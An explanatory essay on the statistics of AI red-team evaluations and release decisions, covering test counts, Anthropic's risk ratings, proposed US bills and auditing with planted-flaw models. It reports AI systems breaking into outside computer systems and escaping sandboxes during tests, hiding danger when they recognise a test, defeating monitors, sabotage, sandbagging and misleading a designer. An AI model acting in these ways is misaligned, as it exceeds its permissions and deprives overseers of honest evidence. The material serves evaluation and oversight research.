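Before releasing a model, companies commonly red-team it by giving it prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence it provides when a model passes every test.

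Let *q*₁ be the probability that one test elicits harm from a dangerous system, and *q*₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. The probabilities of passing are 1 − *q*₁ and 1 − *q*₀. If the tests are independent, the probability of passing all *n* is the probability of passing one, multiplied by itself *n* times. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is therefore

Λ = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

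In Kaur's main examples, an acceptable system has half the harm rate of a dangerous one. If those rates are 0.5% and 1%, each passed test multiplies the odds of danger by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. One passed test therefore barely changes the odds, but the effect compounds over many passed tests.

Kaur derives the same threshold as before, under the name τ, so release is justified when Λ ≤ β*. Setting Λ equal to β* and taking logarithms gives the number of clean tests required:

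*n* = ln(β*) / ln[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]

One rounds the number of tests up to the next whole number. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, so β* is 0.01. The inspector from earlier weighs the two errors the same way but thinks only 2% of systems are dangerous, so his β* is 0.49.

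| Harm rate if dangerous | Harm rate if acceptable | Clean tests for β* = 0.01 | Clean tests for β* = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 | 142 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 | 1,426 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 92,097 | 14,266 |

Both the regulator and the inspector release a system once the probability of danger falls to 0.99%. The inspector needs far fewer tests because his prior is 2%, while the regulator's is 50%. If the inspector's prior were below 0.99%, β* would exceed 1 and he should release the system without any tests.

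The number of tests depends much more on the harm rate than on the costs. Making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the number of tests by ten. Doubling the cost of a miss adds only a fixed number at a given harm rate, 138 tests at 1% and about 13,900 at 0.01%. People who disagree about costs by a factor of ten would therefore differ by fewer than 500 tests at the 1% rate.

The number of tests also depends on how often an acceptable system produces the harm. Suppose a dangerous system produces it 1% of the time. If an acceptable system never did, the inspector would need only 71 tests. If it did 0.9% of the time, he would need 707, because the two kinds of system would behave almost alike.

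Public collections of prompts can meet the easier requirements. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, is large enough for the inspector at a 1% harm rate but not for the regulator. The largest of the eight collections that Kaur reviews has 2,100 items, far fewer than either the inspector or the regulator needs at 0.01%. Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as the practical limit, so neither could run enough tests for harms at a rate of 0.001%.

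### One failure against a clean run

Even an acceptable system may be unlikely to pass every required test. When the acceptable harm rate is half the dangerous one, the probability that an acceptable system passes them all is roughly β*. This is 49% for the inspector's 142 tests and 1% for the regulator's 915, of which an acceptable system would fail between four and five on average. A regulator who insisted on a clean run would therefore hold back almost every acceptable system.

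The rule doesn't require a clean run, however, because failures also have likelihood ratios. A failure is twice as probable from a dangerous system as from an acceptable one, so a run with exactly one failure has about twice the likelihood ratio of a clean run. The next table shows both ratios for 520 tests.

| Harm rate if dangerous | Λ of a clean run | Λ of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
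| 0.2% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

When the harm is rare, both kinds of system would probably produce a clean run, so a clean run barely changes the odds, while a single failure almost doubles them. Kaur calculates that the two results are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of 0.133%. Above that rate, the clean run is stronger evidence.

Kaur describes the clean run as "outweighing" a failure at these higher rates, which is slightly misleading because the two results support the same conclusion above about 0.27%. At a 1% rate, a dangerous system would fail about five of the 520 tests, so a single failure is itself evidence of safety.

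The inspector should therefore count failures. With 520 tests and a 1% harm rate, the likelihood ratio is 0.29 after two failures and 0.59 after three, so he should release the system if it fails at most twice. He would then release 52% of acceptable systems and 11% of dangerous ones, with an expected loss of 0.69 per system. If he released only systems with no failures, the expected loss would be 0.92, not much better than the 0.98 from withholding every system.

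This tolerance makes sense only if the danger depends on how often the harm occurs. For some harms, such as designing a new biological weapon, the worry is that the system can do it at all. Kaur treats this capability as a separate pair of hypotheses. If a harmful output can be reproduced, and the procedure would wrongly report such a finding 2% of the time, the finding has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.02, or 50. A clean run has a ratio of about 1 if the harm is rare, because even a capable system would seldom produce it.

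### Tests that aren't independent

Prompt collections often contain many variants of the same few templates, and a model that passes one variant will probably pass the others. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the inspector would need about 480 tests instead of 142, and about 48,500 instead of 14,266. Kaur regards the correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for formal reports.

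In an older disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted only prompts, so readers can't work out the rate per response. A release decision requires that rate because users receive individual responses.

The choice of unit can greatly change an estimate. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in an initial set of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. A later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found four in total. The rate is one incident per 47,000 transcripts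 in the first set and one per 120 million in the second, a difference of more than 2,500-fold. The smaller set is more relevant to a model with internet access. But all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner, so the 141,000 transcripts amount to far fewer than 141,000 independent trials.

Skilled testers can get stronger evidence from fewer trials. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that would elicit harm from 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign elicits no harm, Λ is 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, which is as strong as 436 clean prompts at a 1% harm rate. A high success rate against dangerous systems is not enough, however. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure gives a Λ of 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, and the inspector should still withhold the system. An expert who adapts each of a hundred prompts to the previous answers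 has run only one trial. Measuring *q*₁ for such a campaign requires a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability.

### Anthropic's risk ratings in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on pass-or-fail capability thresholds and more on overall risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of one of the company's system cards.

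Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a series of numbered claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the arithmetic behind these claims. Risk is the total catastrophic harm that Anthropic expects from misaligned behaviour despite its safeguards. For each kind of misalignment, it is the product of three factors: the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent. Most of these factors are rated in words. For example, the probability of known misalignment is high because Anthropic has seen it, but the expected harm is low.

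This product resembles P(danger | *e*) × C_M, which the rule compares with P(no danger | *e*) × C_FA, the expected cost of needlessly holding a model back. A rating of expected harm can't justify a release without some judgment about the second quantity, even if only that the benefits are large.

Anthropic's risk ratings rose during the year. In April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In July it gave Opus 5 the same "very low" rating as Fable 5, because it had found no new concerning alignment properties. The rating rose to "low" in August, and in September Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

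The July assessment looks like an update by Bayes' rule. Fable 5's rating serves as the prior, and the tests leave it unchanged, as evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1 would. The August update moved the rating towards danger by an unstated amount. Anthropic released models under both ratings, so both are below whatever level would make it withhold a model.

| Input | How it appears in Anthropic's assessments |
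|---|---|
| Danger | Stated as named threats, mostly without a rate |
| Prior | Implied by the ratings of earlier models |
| Likelihood ratios | Partly implied by tests and by experiments on deliberately misaligned models |
| Miss cost | Stated in words, as catastrophic harm |
| False-alarm cost | Implied by efforts to block fewer harmless requests |
| β* | Absent as a number |

Pogorelec reports that in the November assessment of Mythos 5.2, the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment) in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but a likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses about the same model, not two models. To calculate one, Anthropic would need to know how often dangerous models produce a result as low as 3.1%, and how often acceptable models do.

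In a biology exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that the work of teams using Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for teams using Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross Anthropic's next biology threshold, but he asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. He writes that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", although he thinks they usually lead to good decisions.

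Outside evaluators also use words rather than numbers. METR (2026), a research organisation that tested Mythos 5.2 before release, was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development. In nine public documents about frontier models from more than one company, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. None of the documents described how far the tests depended on one another.

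### When silence is evidence

Much of the August report's argument rests on signs that Anthropic looked for and did not see. The LessWrong post points out that this argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the company's oversight.

The likelihood ratio shows why that claim matters so much. Suppose a dangerous model would show signs of danger 90% of the time, and an acceptable one would show misleading signs 5% of the time. Seeing no signs then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, or 0.11, which is low enough for the inspector to release the model. If a dangerous model could hide well enough to show signs only 45% of the time, the ratio would be 0.55/0.95, or 0.58, and the inspector should withhold the model even though he has still seen no signs.

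Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and he expects this to undermine the tests much more if the model is dangerous. This effect raises the numerator of the likelihood ratio and leaves the denominator unchanged. He also points out that Anthropic discovered the accidental internet access in its evaluations only in a retrospective review, so its monitoring may miss more than Anthropic assumes.

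Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably try to cause harm more than once, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. If each attempt had a 20% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of ten independent attempts would be 89%. But if the same trick defeated the monitor every time, ten attempts would be little easier to catch than one. The argument therefore depends on the same independence assumption as an argument from a clean run of tests.

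### Judgment in words and in numbers

The first argument for verbal ratings is that the rule's inputs are uncertain. Nobody has observed how often frontier models cause a catastrophe, so a prior of 2% would be a guess, and multiplying it by a guessed cost ratio could make the result look more reliable than it is. The different kinds of evidence, such as test scores, incidents and studies of a model's internal workings, may also share the same flaws, in which case multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would overstate their combined strength. Kaur concedes that the harm rates in the analysis are assumptions and that *q*₀ is especially hard to estimate.

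A verbal judgment can also reflect doubts about the argument itself. Mowshowitz says the claims in the August report added up to a "very low" risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. He thinks this was right. Outsiders can also check a verbal case. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 report, the reviewers graded the reasoning and information behind each claim and said whether they agreed with it.

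But verbal ratings can hide disagreements that affect the decision. One manager might use "low" for a 0.5% probability of danger and another for 5%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the first should release the model and the second should withhold it. A threshold without a number is also easy to move. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to revise a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer them to keep to it even then, because such commitments are meant to settle the response in advance. Companies could still revise a numerical threshold, but the change would be visible.

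Kaur's proposed reporting form includes the prior odds and cost ratio behind the threshold, the estimates of *q*₁ and *q*₀, and the likelihood ratio that the tests achieved. Even rough values can be useful. Suppose a committee agrees on a cost ratio of 100 to 1, and a model passes 520 independent tests for a harm with a dangerous rate of 1%. The result justifies release for every member whose prior is below about 12%, so those members don't need to settle whether the prior should be 2% or 10%.

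If the dangerous rate is 0.01%, the same clean run changes the decision only for a member whose prior is between 0.99% and 1.02%. A member with a lower prior would have released the model without the tests, and one with a higher prior should still withhold it. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends that a company say openly when it could not certify the model with any feasible number of clean tests, and name the other evidence it relies on.

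## Whether danger is a yes-or-no state

The inspector, the doctor and the company planning a release all treat danger as either present or absent. This is one of five premises used to derive β*. The second is that the observer either acts or doesn't. The third is that the probability of each piece of evidence depends only on whether danger is present, and the fourth is that the loss depends only on that and the action. The fifth is that the observer can give a meaningful prior probability of danger for the particular case. All five are nearly true of a suitcase, which either contains a weapon or doesn't and can't react to the X-ray, but each is doubtful for an AI system.

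### Merging grades of danger

Anyone can turn a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question by setting a cutoff, such as a harm rate of 1%. But the same cutoff may classify both a system that sometimes leaks passwords and one that could help someone start a pandemic as dangerous, although failing to detect the second is far worse.

Suppose systems come in three grades, and the inspector finds a fault that most moderate systems have and no severe system has.

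| | Harmless | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Loss from not acting | 0 | 2 | 500 |
| Loss from acting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the fault | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

If the inspector merges moderate and severe systems into one dangerous class, the prior odds against danger are 9 to 1. Nine-tenths of the class is moderate, so a dangerous system has the fault with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the likelihood ratio is 0.72/0.2 = 3.6. The average miss cost is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 500 = 51.8, so β* is 9/51.8, or about 0.17. The likelihood ratio exceeds this threshold, so he should apparently withdraw the system.

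Keeping the grades separate reverses the decision. Withdrawing systems with the fault adds 0.90 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18 to the average loss per system, while leaving them in service adds only 0.09 × 0.8 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 × 500 = 0.144.

The fault raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 29%, but it also rules out the only grade of danger for which a miss causes a large loss. After the inspector sees the fault, the loss from a miss is 2 instead of 51.8. The threshold for that loss is 9/2, or 4.5, and the fault's likelihood ratio of 3.6 is below it.

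When the fault is absent, the probability of danger falls to about 3.7%, but the inspector should still withdraw the system because severe danger remains possible. He should therefore withdraw it when the merged likelihood ratio is 0.35 but not when it is 3.6. No threshold on that ratio can produce this rule. If he merges the classes, his best option is to withdraw every system, which gives an expected loss of 0.90 instead of 0.864.

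Merging is safe if the evidence doesn't change the expected cost of a miss within the merged class. For each piece of evidence *e*, the sum

Σ P(grade | danger, *e*) × C_M(grade)

must equal the average miss cost before anyone sees *e*. This is true if all the merged grades have the same miss cost, or if the evidence is equally probable in all of them. Had the fault occurred in 72% of moderate systems and 72% of severe ones, the likelihood ratio would still have been 3.6, and withdrawing the system would have been right by a wide margin. Merging can also give the right decision when the condition fails. In this example it does so as long as the expected miss cost after seeing the fault is above 2.5.

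In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) gives a rule for choosing between two actions that works for any number of states without merging them. The rule is to multiply each state's probability by the first action's utility minus the second's, and to choose the first action if the products add up to more than zero. After the fault, the three grades have probabilities of 71.4%, 28.6% and 0, and the advantages of withdrawing are −1, 2 and 500. The total is −0.14, so the inspector should leave the system in service.

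To use this rule, he needs the probability of the evidence in every grade, including the rarest. If 0.72% of severe systems had the fault, the two actions would be equally good, and above that rate he should withdraw the system. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, he would have to examine more than 400 severe systems and find the fault in none.

### Danger that depends on users and safeguards

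The loss from releasing an AI model also depends on its users and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues include the guardrail in their definition of a dangerous predictor, but they exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. They calculate the probability of harm from what an ideal reasoner would expect given the available data. A malicious user could still cause the harm with a predictor that is safe by their definition.

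The derivation of β* also assumes that the state is already settled when the action is chosen. This assumption fails if adding safeguards makes a dangerous model acceptable, because the action then changes the state. One can fix this by defining the state as what the model would do in each possible deployment, and the action as the choice of deployment.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a company's model can carry out serious cyberattacks. If it can, releasing it to vetted organisations would cause a loss of 20 units, and releasing it to everyone else would add another 2,000. If it can't, withholding it from the vetted organisations would cause a loss of 1 unit, and withholding it from everyone else would add another 10. To minimise expected loss, the company should withhold the model from a group when the posterior probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/21 (4.8%) for the vetted organisations,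 or 10/2,010 (0.5%) for everyone else. At 1%, it should release the model to the vetted organisations but not to everyone else, although the model and the evidence about it are the same.

The repair becomes harder to use as the number of deployments grows. If a model can be harmful or harmless in each, two deployments give four possible states and ten give 1,024. People also find uses that nobody listed before release, so a company may need to reconsider its decision when the users or safeguards change.

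### Systems that respond to being tested

An AI system, unlike a suitcase, may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. The evidence then depends on the system's aims and the design of the test, as well as on whether the system is dangerous.

The inspector could divide dangerous systems into those that hide and those that don't. Suppose the ones that don't hide pass a test 10% of the time, while hiding systems and acceptable systems both pass 95% of the time. With his β* of 0.49, he should release a passing system only if fewer than about 43% of dangerous systems hide. But he can't use this test to estimate that share, because hiding systems pass it as often as acceptable ones.

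*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an extreme version of the problem. A designer wants an AI's advice on which patients need a risky treatment, but she doesn't know whether the AI's goal is the same as hers or exactly the opposite. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating anyone is worth 0.

She knows from past data that 40% of patients need the treatment. She gives the AI a new attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks it what share of each group needs the treatment. She then treats every group for which the AI's answer is at least half.

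Suppose the 40% group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the designer gains 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI reports that nobody in that group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the other group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches her data. She treats 60% of the patients, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient. Both kinds of AI always pass a check against the known data, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 1.

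Fudenberg and Liang limit how much influence the AI has, without trying to find out which kind it is. The designer could choose an attribute that singles out just under 20% of the patients. To have the remaining patients treated, a misaligned AI would have to report that at least half of them need it. That half alone would be more than 40% of all patients, which contradicts the designer's data. The AI can therefore mislead her only about the small group.

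| Designer's choice | Share of patients the AI can single out | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Trust | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

If she weights the best and worst cases by the probabilities that the AI is aligned and misaligned, she should trust the AI when the chance of misalignment is below one-third, hedge when it is between one-third and one-half, and ignore the AI when it is above one-half.

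Hedging halves what an aligned AI can contribute. It also works only because the designer has reliable data on the overall need for treatment and makes the final decision herself. An AI agent that acts on its own has no such check. But the worst case assumes an all-knowing AI whose aims are the exact reverse of hers, and a system whose aims merely differed from hers might do less damage.

Testers can also try to make the evidence informative again. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues in which the AI doesn't know which tasks are tests and can't fully remember earlier ones. Given enough tests, a misaligned AI either reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection. This result depends on the AI being unable to tell tests from real work.

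### More actions, more cutoffs

Two cutoffs separate the three actions of trusting, hedging and distrusting. The inspector would also have two cutoffs if he could restrict a system instead of withdrawing it. The following table uses one false alarm as the unit of loss.

| Action | Loss if the system is safe | Loss if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Leave in service | 0 | 100 |
| Restrict | 0.2 | 10 |
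| Withdraw | 1 | 0 |

The usual formula applies to each neighbouring pair of actions. Compared with leaving a system in service, restricting it adds a loss of 0.2 if it is safe and avoids a loss of 90 if it is dangerous. With prior odds of 49 to 1 against danger, the likelihood-ratio threshold for restricting is 49 × 0.2/90, or about 0.11. Compared with restricting the system, withdrawing it adds a loss of 0.8 if it is safe and avoids a loss of 10 if it is dangerous, so the threshold for withdrawing is 49 × 0.8/10, or about 3.9. He should therefore restrict a system when the posterior probability of danger is between 0.22% and 7.4%, and withdraw it above that.

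His pass-fail test had likelihood ratios of 16 for a positive result and 0.21 for a negative one. He should therefore withdraw the systems that test positive and restrict those that test negative, instead of leaving the latter in service as he did before. Adding the option to restrict systems reduces his expected loss from 0.449 to 0.275 per system.

Some intermediate actions are not worth having. If restricting a safe system would lose half as much benefit as withdrawing it, but restricting a dangerous one would prevent only 40% of the harm, restriction would not be the best choice at any probability of danger. The inspector therefore has to know how well a restriction works before he can set its cutoffs. For a new safeguard on a new AI system, its effectiveness may be as uncertain as the danger.

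### Laws that require a verdict

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that US lawmakers had put forward by early December 2026 to let the government block dangerous AI models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

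Danger comes in degrees, but an official who can only approve or refuse a model has to treat it as yes-or-no. For the inspector, losing the option to restrict would raise the expected loss from 0.275 back to 0.449. A binary decision has advantages that this calculation omits. The company knows whether it may release its model, and a court can review whether the official had good grounds for refusing.

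A legal definition can also put different grades of danger in one category. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the July version of the FRONTIER Act tied its emergency powers to "catastrophic risk", and one test was 50 or more deaths or serious injuries. A model that would seriously injure 50 people and one that would kill millions both meet that test, while a model that would seriously injure 49 doesn't. Officials who relied only on the category could make the inspector's mistake if their evidence pointed to the lesser harm and ruled out the greater one.

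Other provisions avoid the hidden state by listing observable events. The July bill's "critical safety incidents" included loss of control, some kinds of deception by the model, and unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies report any case in which a model's unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

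Such events are easier to verify than a disposition to cause harm, but they are only evidence of it. The LessWrong post points out that mandatory reports of escapes from test environments could become rarer either because models stop trying to escape or because they try only when nobody is watching.

Graduated powers come closer to the rule for several actions. The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The government's emergency orders would also be graduated, starting with limits on how fast a model can run. The SAFE AI Act would also let a federal AI centre require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues note that most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to come into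 effect, but orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. Until then, the government could halt a model but would lack most of the milder options.

None of these descriptions specifies how probable the harm must be. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". This phrase covers severity and timing. An official who reads it as "probably dangerous" would not stop a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if the cost of a miss were high enough to justify stopping it.

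### Accepting that a system is dangerous

An official may have to declare a model dangerous before blocking it. In the 1950s, philosophers of science disagreed about whether accepting such a statement is itself a decision that can have bad consequences.

Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists must decide when evidence is strong enough to accept or reject a hypothesis, because no evidence ever proves one completely. How strong the evidence must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists were, before the first atomic test, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

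On Rudner's view, an evaluator who declares an AI system safe or dangerous has already weighed misses against false alarms, perhaps without noticing. He thought that scientists who make such judgments unconsciously leave part of the scientific method out of control, and that objectivity requires them to be precise about these judgments. By that standard, an evaluator should publish the cost ratio along with the verdict.

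Jeffrey replied that accepting a hypothesis has no definite consequences until someone says what action will follow. Suppose a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. If the probability that the vaccine is free from active polio virus falls between the vet's cutoff and the doctor's, a scientist who simply accepts or rejects that statement will give one of them the wrong answer. Applying the doctor's stricter standard to everyone would, in that case, give the vet the wrong answer. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide how to act.

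The same conflict can arise over AI. Suppose an evaluator finds a 3% chance that a system will fail badly in use. A power company for which a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm has a cutoff of 0.99%, so it should not use the system. A game studio for which a miss is only 10 times as bad has a cutoff of 9.1%, so it should. Labeling the system either "dangerous" or "safe" would therefore mislead one of them.

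Jeffrey's account also explains precaution better. If the inspector accepted "this system is dangerous" whenever its probability exceeded his cutoff, he would accept it at just above 0.99%, when it is almost certainly false. He can withdraw the system without believing it is dangerous, just as a screener can open a bag that is probably harmless.

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. To report a probability of 3%, he argued, is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, which requires another judgment about whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that ordinary science looks nothing like his account, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without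 giving their probability.

The objection matters in practice even if Jeffrey is right about the logic. Suppose the evidence is compatible with anything from 1% to 8%. The evaluator must decide whether to report 3%, the whole range or the cautious upper end, and a client with a cutoff of 5% may act differently depending on which one it gets. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She argues that these scientists must make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

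The two accounts largely agree once a law attaches an action to a verdict. If a verdict that a model is dangerous automatically blocks it, the verdict has definite consequences, and the official should reach it only when blocking the model is the better action. "Dangerous" then has a legal meaning beyond its ordinary one. People who later want to use the verdict for another purpose, such as deciding whether to run the model inside a closed laboratory, should instead use the probability on which it was based.

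### A probability for one system

Jeffrey's proposal requires a meaningful probability for a particular system. A prevalence of 2% is easy to interpret for a large batch, because it predicts how many systems will turn out to be dangerous. But a new AI model isn't a random draw from a batch, and it will either cause the harm or not. Jeffrey reports that the most influential statisticians of his time thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning any probabilities to hypotheses, including zero or equal probabilities.

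The usual defence treats the prior as a degree of belief, which bets can reveal. In Jeffrey's example, someone who will offer odds of at most 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating believes it about four times as strongly as the opposite. He compares such odds to a mercury thermometer, which is reliable only within a certain range. The stakes must be large enough to interest the person but small compared with their wealth. A bet on a catastrophe is harder to use, because the winner may be unable to collect.

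Betting odds show only what someone believes, and the belief may be unreasonable. A company could look for an objective prior in the record of earlier models, but it would have to decide which ones are similar enough to the new one. Counting every released model would probably make danger look rare, while counting only the most capable ones would leave very few cases.

Wald's minimax rule avoids choosing a prior, but Jeffrey thought it was too pessimistic as a general policy. It leads people to act as if nature had picked the probabilities that are worst for them personally. The minimax inspector with a graded score and a miss cost of 100 acts as if 15.8% of systems were dangerous. If he considered a miss twice as bad, he would act as if only about 12% were, though nothing about the systems had changed. Jeffrey accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said nobody had explained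 when.

A less drastic approach is to check whether the decision is the same for every prior that informed people consider reasonable. With two actions, the inspector's colleagues can all follow his pass-fail test if their priors lie between about 0.06% and 4.5%. A colleague whose prior is 10% should withdraw a system even after a negative result, and only stronger evidence of safety could lead that colleague to the same decision as the others.

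## Estimating likelihood ratios without known dangerous systems

The inspector's colleagues can disagree about the prior and still reach the same decision, but they must agree on how strong the evidence is. The 80% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate of the inspector's pass-fail test were assumptions. To measure them, he would need one group of systems known to be dangerous and another known to be safe. Metz and colleagues required the same of studies in medical imaging.

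For catastrophic AI risks, estimating the numerator of Λ requires dangerous systems, and there are no agreed examples. Estimating the denominator requires safe systems, and although ordinary models are plentiful, nobody has shown that they are all safe. Suppose the inspector treats 60 ordinary models as safe, but three are dangerous. His test would flag about 5.3 of the 60 on average, so he would estimate its false-alarm rate at 8.8% instead of 5%, and Λ for a positive result at about 9 instead of 16.

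Researchers therefore use substitutes for known cases, and each measures something slightly different from what Λ requires.

### Models with a planted flaw

A developer can create a positive control by training a flaw into a model, then test whether auditors find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden goal of exploiting the way it was graded. That is a hit rate of 75%, but with so few teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. People also can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so later studies have used AI agents as auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

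Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger collection of 56 models, all from the same base model. Each has one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their flaw from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its flaw, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

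The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best additional tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text. The way the researchers planted the flaw made an even bigger difference. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest kind.

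Every model in the collection has a planted flaw, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. Suppose an investigator could also report finding nothing, and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.14 if the hit rate were 86.6%, and 0.82 if it were 22.2%. The inspector, whose β* is 0.49, should leave the system in service in the first case and withdraw it in the second.

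Two exercises did include harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two benign versions. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. That hit rate is for the researcher and the auditor together, because the auditor's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging over many transcripts hid it.

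*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game in which one team tried to mislead the auditors. The auditors at first classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones.

### How planted flaws differ from real ones

A hit rate measured on positive controls is useful only if real dangerous systems are about as easy to detect as the controls. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that they are harder. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas a flaw that developed during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model. Treutlein's saboteurs were also easy to catch, but because they sometimes wrote down their intentions.

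Training can also damage a model in unrelated ways. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 published models with a hidden decision rule and trained new copies to follow the same rules using another method. The published versions kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation but only 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. The new copies did significantly better on both.

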